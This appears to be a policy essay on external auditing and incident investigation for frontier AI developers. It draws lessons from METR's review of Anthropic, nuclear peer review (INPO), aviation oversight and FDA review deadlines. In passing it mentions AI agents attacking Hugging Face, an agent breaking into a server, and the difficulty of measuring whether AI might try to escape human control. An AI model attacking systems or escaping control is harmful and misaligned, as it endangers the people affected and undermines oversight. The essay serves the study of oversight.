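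METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on models it expected to build, not on current ones, so the filing does not prove that the review changed Anthropic's position. Still, METR was willing to contradict the company it was reviewing. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

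Anthropic said that it had redacted most of METR's most informative evidence to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it may even be good for safety, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the whole industry. But readers outside the company cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or Anthropic.

Anthropic could also decide what METR looked at. Halfway through, according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have continued the check.

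In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic weakens the charge about independence, but not the other two. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is little more than half a year's work for one person, at a company with thousands of employees.

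More staff would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned that talk of auditing was running ahead of the science. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, Cotra points out, and companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor can already check whether a company has followed its own framework, but researchers must judge whether the framework is good enough, and they need the evidence that companies redact.

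No public authority is known to have received the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A simpler arrangement would be a law requiring auditors to give the full report to a regulator and publish a redacted version. The company could then keep its secrets from competitors while the regulator used its legal powers to check the redactions.

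### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry has roughly such an arrangement. On 28 March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread their instruments. A presidential commission blamed the industry's attitudes as well as the equipment, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

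INPO sends a team to each plant, usually about every two years. Some members are INPO employees, and others are "peers" from other utilities who do the same jobs as the people they are watching. The team observes work at the plant and compares it with written performance objectives. One objective was that managers should monitor the plant's activities to improve them. At one plant, the inspectors recorded that managers were not involved enough in daily work and recommended that they observe operations more often.

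The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It visits badly rated plants sooner and more often. The ratings are confidential, but other chief executives learn them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, describes the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each of their plants had done. Those with poor ratings had to sit through this in front of people whose opinion mattered to them.

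Utilities also have a financial reason to do well in INPO's evaluations, because a poor one could raise their insurance premiums even if nothing has gone wrong. In the 1980s, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insurance. It also came to consider the ratings when setting premiums, as the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted in 2011.

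The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant, backs up INPO. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO unique because the utilities oversee it but have given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members. The two bodies work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the official American account of reactor safety. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations, but the public cannot. A campaign group sued for INPO reports in the NRC's files and lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep such voluntary submissions secret.

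### Peach Bottom

A case from the 1980s shows how much INPO needed the NRC. The details are public because Austin, then president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to a member of the company's board (Austin 1988). The letter is INPO's own account, so it presents INPO's warnings favorably.

In December 1984 INPO inspectors found clear signs of decline at the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate visited Philadelphia to repeat the message. That autumn the rating improved to 4.

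On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had not discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional, and they told the NRC after complaints to the company's managers had achieved nothing. Witnesses later said that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights, and that on one occasion everybody in the control room was asleep.

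INPO had therefore warned the company's leaders for more than two years without getting the change it wanted. It became more forceful after the shutdown. When the company refused to show INPO the interviews from an internal investigation, Pate insisted until the company gave way. In September 1987 INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. In a letter to the company in January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the culture at the top of the company. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

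Austin resigned as president on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group named after Three Mile Island. The plant stayed shut until 1989. INPO had understood the cause of the trouble earlier and better than the company, but the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC stopped the reactors and the owners were losing money every day.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s but now usually had none. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration show the reactors' output as a share of what they could have produced at full power.

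| Year | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56 per cent |
| 1990 | 66 per cent |
| 2000 | 88 per cent |

No American reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, but meltdowns were also rare before INPO, so the record is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning at the same time, and operators gained experience. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when some weak plants closed and larger companies began to buy up others. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10 per cent increase in reactors' operating performance. But the timing of the rise also fits Rees's account, in which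 INPO gained much of its influence after Peach Bottom.

A reliable plant is also not necessarily safe. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. The letters from Peach Bottom are better evidence for INPO than the national statistics, because they show experienced inspectors identifying the right problem early and taking it to the right people.

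### Would the model work for AI developers?

Utilities accepted INPO mainly for the reason Rees's title gives: an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island had done. Congress had also linked them financially in 1975, by requiring every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor, for a common pool of roughly $15 billion. Each utility therefore has a strong interest in how safely the others run their plants.

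AI developers share some of this risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians in London and Brussels called for stricter treatment of the whole industry. But a developer can also gain from a rival's accident by winning its customers and engineers. When INPO was founded, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by telling one in Michigan how it had prevented a fault.

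Peer review is the part of INPO's model that competition would damage most. INPO's members could let peers from other plants watch them work because they had few secrets from each other. Anthropic would be unlikely to let OpenAI engineers examine how it trains its models, and it redacted METR's report to keep such information from rivals. An AI version of INPO would need full-time inspectors under strict confidentiality, perhaps including former employees of the developers. INPO was persuasive partly because its criticism came from people currently doing the same job, and an AI version would lose that advantage.

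The oil industry is a closer comparison for AI. The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, but recognised that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside it.

Congress could give AI developers a common financial interest by making them insure each other, as reactor operators do. If each had to pay a share of the damage from any developer's catastrophe, all of them would want strict inspections of the most careless one. The shares would be hard to set because nobody can yet estimate the risk. Cautious developers would also resent paying for a reckless rival, but that resentment would push them to demand inspections.

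INPO's standards could last because reactors changed slowly, and inspectors with twenty years of experience knew what a well-run plant looked like. No one has comparable experience with AI agents that do research. Even INPO has had little contact with some new reactor companies, many of them working on very small reactors, according to its representative in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview with the American Nuclear Society. An association of today's leading AI developers could similarly miss a new competitor, unless the law made membership compulsory.

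The most important difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC. California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its duties, but no American agency can order one to shut down a dangerous model, as the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down. Without an agency that has this power, an auditor that found a lapse as serious as operators sleeping on duty could warn the chief executive for years without getting it fixed.

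### Who pays and chooses the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to please the client. American lawmakers confronted this problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and made lead partners rotate after five years. It also created a board to inspect auditors, paid for by a levy on listed companies and brokers. But the audited company still chooses and pays its audit firm.

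*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a more radical remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For the experiment, the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

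Neither remedy transfers fully to AI auditing. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, but it needs the company's permission to conduct another. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. An accountancy firm would struggle to defend such ties.

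Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet its list of evaluators includes Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A voluntary standard helps honest evaluators explain their terms, but a developer can look for an evaluator that has not adopted it.

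A state could combine these remedies. New York can already charge developers for supervision, and such a levy could also pay auditors assigned by the state. With a legal right of access, auditors would not need to stay on good terms with the company, and a ban on joining it for a year or two after the audit would reduce the influence of job offers. A regulator could also repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as in Gujarat. Similar protections would matter in Britain if the government took up the proposal to support private auditors. The American aviation regulator's delegation of checks to Boeing's own employees illustrates the risk of omitting such protections.

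Random assignment requires several capable auditors, and there are only a few for frontier models. Gujarat's auditors measured smoke with known instruments, but an AI auditor needs secure computers, a lot of computing power, and staff who could earn far more at the company they are auditing. Illinois's first audits are due in a little over a year, and a shortage of auditors would give developers a good excuse to choose their own.

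## Aviation: separate bodies for certifying and for investigating

In American aviation, employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the safety checking on the government's behalf, and three public bodies share the rest of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot make anyone adopt them. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. Separating these tasks took several decades and a number of crashes.

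### How the investigators left the regulator

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft, wrote the safety rules and investigated crashes, while promoting the industry. In 1935 an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's report mostly blamed the airline, but a congressional inquiry found faults in the department's own procedures and navigation aids. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, Congress concluded that the department was reluctant to admit its rules might have contributed to accidents and worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective.

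In 1938 Congress created an independent Air Safety Board, which President Roosevelt abolished in a reorganisation two years later. Its successor both investigated accidents and wrote safety rules, so the old conflict returned. Congress moved the rule-writing to the new FAA in 1958, and the NTSB took over investigations in 1967. The NTSB, like the FAA, was at first part of the Department of Transportation. Congress took it out in 1974, reasoning that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The FAA kept its duty to promote aviation until October 1996. Lunken traces that change to criticism of the agency after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May of that year (*What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*).

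Five members run the NTSB. The president nominates them for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and the law allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The White House nevertheless dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB depends on annual appropriations from Congress, and the president requested $145 million for fiscal 2026, according to the agency. Staffing is a more immediate worry. The NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* counts 416 employees, against the 445 that Congress wanted, and about a quarter of the staff could retire within a year.

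### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains.

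The FAA started a reporting programme within about five months of the crash. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run a new system and agreed to pay for it. NASA began work in April 1976, 16 months after the crash. Britain set up a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985. In 2013, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, brought into effect an annex to its founding treaty that covers voluntary reporting.

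A pilot, mechanic or controller who sends NASA a report gets something in return. Even if the FAA finds that the person broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence,
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years, and
- the person sent the report within ten days.

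Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may call the author for details. They then remove everything that could identify that person and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the number of reports at 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, up from about 400 a month at first. By 2026 NASA generally received more than 10,000 a month.

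The reports describe near-accidents, which are far more common than crashes and would otherwise go mostly unrecorded. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report, and a rise may only mean that more of them trust the system.

### From a crash to a rule

Lessons from a crash usually take years to become binding rules. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Its warning system measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it sounded only seconds before impact. A newer system compared the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and could warn crews much earlier. Colombia led the investigation with help from the NTSB, which then sent recommendations to the FAA.

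| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommends requiring the new system if it proves effective | October 1996 | 10 months |
| FAA proposes a rule | August 1998 | 2 years 8 months |
| FAA publishes the final rule | March 2000 | 4 years 3 months |
| ICAO standard applies to large new airliners | January 2001 | 5 years |
| ICAO standard applies to large existing airliners | January 2003 | 7 years |
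| Last American airliners have to comply | March 2005 | 9 years 3 months |

The investigation and the recommendation took less than a year. The FAA then took about three and a half years to write a rule, because it had to consult the industry and show that the benefits justified the cost. The NTSB does not have to weigh costs this way, so it can say plainly what would have prevented an accident. It can also issue a recommendation before an investigation ends.

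The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967. Of the more than 13,000 it has closed, recipients carried out 82 per cent, a high share for a body that can only advise. But this figure excludes open recommendations, and the NTSB itself judges whether a response is good enough. The FAA's recent record is worse. In 2025 the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA with acceptable responses and six with unacceptable ones, and another 60 remained open with unacceptable responses. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that hundreds of recommendations remain unresolved for years while agencies debate costs and benefits.

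An Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Within 37 days the NTSB had urgently recommended that the FAA keep helicopters and landing aircraft further apart, and the Transportation Secretary acted immediately. The full investigation took a year and produced 50 recommendations. One would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. By September 2026 the FAA had not agreed to require it. The NTSB had by then rated 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Congress could impose the requirement itself, but in July the House and Senate had not yet reconciled their competing bills (Ryan (2026), in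 *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

Flying has become much safer over the long run. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, estimates that an airline passenger's risk of dying worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. In the United States, 16 fatal airline accidents killed 800 people in the fiscal years 1994 to 1996, according to Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges*. From February 2009 until the Washington collision, no major American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

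It is hard to judge the trend from a single year. Fatal airliner accidents worldwide fell from 15 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but deaths aboard rose from 268 to 420, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Better engines, navigation and training also contributed to the long-term improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much of it came from investigations. But many of the improvements, including the terrain warnings, addressed dangers that investigators had identified.

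### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has authorised private engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to do some of the work. In 2005 it began letting companies hold this authority themselves, and choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need another 10,000 employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

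The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its engines were larger and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS originally worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could now trigger MCAS.

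The FAA's specialists did not understand how much more powerful MCAS had become. Boeing described it as an addition to an existing system, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. By late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017.

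Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency.

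On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, after another false reading, and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators.

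The House Transportation Committee's report blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but a panel of American and foreign regulators had reached a similar view in 2019, finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. However, in January 2020 a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the delegation system sound and recommended improving it, on the grounds that the FAA could not keep up with the industry alone.

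Even when delegation is unavoidable, it can weaken the regulator. Engineers learn which parts of a design are dangerous by working through the details, and when the FAA delegated that work, Boeing's engineers gained the experience instead of the FAA's. The agency still had to decide which features were important enough to check itself, but it increasingly had to rely on Boeing's description of them. Boeing presented MCAS as minor, so nobody at the FAA had an obvious reason to take back responsibility for checking it. This could happen without any single act of delegation being reckless. An AI regulator that left all its testing to auditors could lose its judgement in the same way, which is a good reason for it to keep some testers of its own even if auditors could do the work more cheaply.

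In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them FAA advisers, and companies may not pressure these employees. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems and their assumptions about how pilots will react, which the FAA must review before it delegates the related work. The law also authorised money for more FAA specialists. A month earlier, the FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again with software that compares two sensors and does not repeatedly counteract the pilots.

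On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. After a 17-month investigation, it named Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its workers as the cause, and the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing factor. The 2020 law had dealt mainly with design, while this failure occurred in the factory. But once again the FAA had not made Boeing correct a known weakness, this time its repeated failure to follow its own process for removing parts.

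The FAA then limited production of the MAX and sent more of its own inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA staff doing the job in alternate weeks. This arrangement lets the agency keep practising the work it delegates and compare its own findings with Boeing's.

### An investigation board for AI

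*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on "normal accident theory", which holds that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents. If that is right, testing models before release is not enough, and somebody has to learn from the failures that testing misses.

At present, AI accidents are mostly investigated by the organisation that had them. The EU's rules require companies to investigate serious incidents, but providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report what they found, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute investigated its own accident in the summer of 2026, just as the Commerce Department examined its own navigation aids in 1935.

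Several proposals borrow from aviation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* to combine compulsory and voluntary reports with an independent agency that would look for root causes and recommend changes. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub modelled partly on NASA's. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting in the EU from legal liability and set up independent investigators. The paper warns that companies otherwise tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them. American law already limits this risk in aviation by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

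NASA's bargain with pilots would be harder to copy. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and may be more afraid of their employers. An AI version would have to rely on confidentiality and legal protection against dismissal, but it would be difficult to hide who wrote a report about a model that only a dozen people work on.

The proposals also differ on what powers the agency should have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that can obtain information from developers and order them to improve their security. That would make it more powerful than the NTSB, but after a few years it would be investigating accidents that its own orders had failed to prevent. A board that can only recommend changes avoids this conflict but needs a regulator with the power to act on its advice,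 which the United States still lacks for AI. Developers might still make some changes voluntarily. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 safety improvements that companies and agencies had made without a formal recommendation, although many of those companies knew that a regulator could force them to act.

Investigators of an AI failure may have no wreckage to examine. If an agent breaks into a server, much of the evidence may be on its developer's computers, and the developer can delete it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators would need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Aviation had to create much of its evidence too, by requiring aircraft to carry flight recorders. Even so, investigators of the Alaska Airlines accident had no cockpit voice recording because the recorder had overwritten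 it. An AI law would therefore have to specify which logs developers must keep and for how long.

Investigators of AI would also have an advantage over air crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft. A saved model can be run many times, changing one condition at a time. The reruns won't be exact if the agent was using the live internet, and they may show what triggers a failure without explaining why the model behaves that way.

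Another difficulty is speed. Millions of people may use a flawed model on the day of its release, while a major NTSB investigation takes a year or more. On METR's trend, AI time horizons would grow about thirtyfold during an investigation as long as the one into the Alaska Airlines accident, so the final report might describe a model that nobody uses any more. But the 737 MAX aircraft also shared a flaw, and regulators grounded nearly 400 of them within days. An AI board could publish urgent findings early, as the NTSB did 37 days after the Washington collision. On the same trend, horizons would grow by only about a quarter in that time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also correct every copy at once. This is not possible for models whose weights are public, so the objection is hardest to answer for them.

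The cause of a failure may also be a trade secret, such as the way a developer trained its model. Aircraft manufacturers have secrets too, yet the NTSB can examine their records and question their staff, and it explained the missing bolts without publishing how to build a 737. It also lets manufacturers contribute technical knowledge to an investigation but draws the conclusions itself. An AI board with similar powers could read everything and decide what to publish, whereas Anthropic decided what METR could publish about its research. Some explanations would still be hard to publish, because a training method that causes dangerous behaviour may also make models more capable. The board could then give the full account to regulators and warn other developers confidentially, but the public would have to take part of the finding on trust.

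## Medicines and medical devices: fees, deadlines and changes approved in advance

The Federal Aviation Administration was short of engineers, so it let manufacturers do much of the checking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, had a similar shortage by the early 1990s, but it kept reviewing drugs itself and charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, it accepted deadlines for its decisions, and several studies link decisions made just before a deadline to more safety problems later. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them.

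### The bargain of 1992

To sell a new drug, a company sends the FDA the results of its trials, and FDA staff judge whether the drug works and is safe enough for its intended use. In the 1980s their review often took more than two years. Companies lost sales, and people with AIDS died while possible treatments awaited a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and clear its backlog, and agreed to meet performance goals, according to the slides for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The arrangement expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times.

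In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that relies on clinical data and half as much for one that does not, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, with some exceptions. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from appropriations on drug review in fiscal year 2025. Companies therefore paid for about 77 per cent of the work, which employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Fees cover about half of the whole agency's budget, RAPS reports.

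Reviews became much faster. The table combines figures from *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

| Source | Earlier review time | Later review time |
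|---|---|---|
| Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues | Median of 26.6 months (1980 to 1992) | Median of 9.9 months (2012 to 2022) |
| KFF Health News | Average of 33 months (1991) | Average of 19 months (2001) |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Average of more than 29 months (1992) | Median of 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs (2026) |

Congress and the FDA also created several faster routes to approval in these years, though the Chamber, a business lobby, gives the Act all the credit. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the share of new drugs benefiting from at least one special route or designation rose from 49 per cent before the Act to 74 per cent after 2012.

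The FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Since 2012 the review period for entirely new drugs has started only after a 60-day initial check, which explains why the Chamber's medians are two months longer. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. No law compels it to be on time, and a drug whose review runs late stays off the market. But the agency knows that Congress and the companies will look at its record when the fees are next up for renewal.

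### Decisions just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied new drugs that the FDA had approved since the deadlines began. They compared what happened once patients were taking the drugs, between those approved in the last two months before a deadline and those approved at any other time.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
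|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With a ratio of 5.5, if companies had to withdraw 2 of every 100 drugs approved at other times, they would have to withdraw about 10 of every 100 approved just before a deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare.

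FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after they corrected the errors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using a larger sample of 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The odds ratio was 6.92 for withdrawals and 3.27 for black-box warnings, while the difference in discontinued forms was no longer significant. The standard error for withdrawals implies a range from about 1.5 to 32, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

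The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions is much firmer. Carpenter and colleagues examined approval times for 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. When the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak in approvals moved with it.

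It is harder to show that haste caused the safety problems. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a doubtful one may still be under review when the deadline arrives, and might have had safety problems whenever they approved it. Findings published by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in 2017 fit this explanation. According to HealthDay, safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, and less frequent than usual among those the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. The 2012 study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but acknowledges that hidden differences between the drugs could remain.

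*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this difficulty by comparing drugs by their approval dates. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, although no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these periods were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The date does not make a drug harder to judge, although officials might still choose which files to finish first. The result also suggests that regulators would sometimes rush even without formal deadlines.

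The studies suggest that hurried reviews probably caused some harm, though nobody knows how much. The benefits may still have outweighed it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the Act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew had cut short lives by at most about 56,000 years in total.

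Whether faster approval makes drugs less safe may depend on how an agency speeds up. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the label and consult outside advisers. FDA employees told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing labels, and drugs reviewed under deadlines went to an advisory committee less often. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites newer research as evidence that faster approval need not make drugs less safe. But that research concerned the "breakthrough" designation, under which senior FDA staff advise a company intensively while it is still developing a drug, rather than deadlines for finishing a review.

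The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a research brief on the calendar study, suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before the final decision. The FDA and the industry have proposed a simpler remedy for the next renewal, a one-time extension that the agency could choose to give itself, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A reviewer with doubts about a drug could then ask for more time without hurting the agency's record of meeting deadlines.

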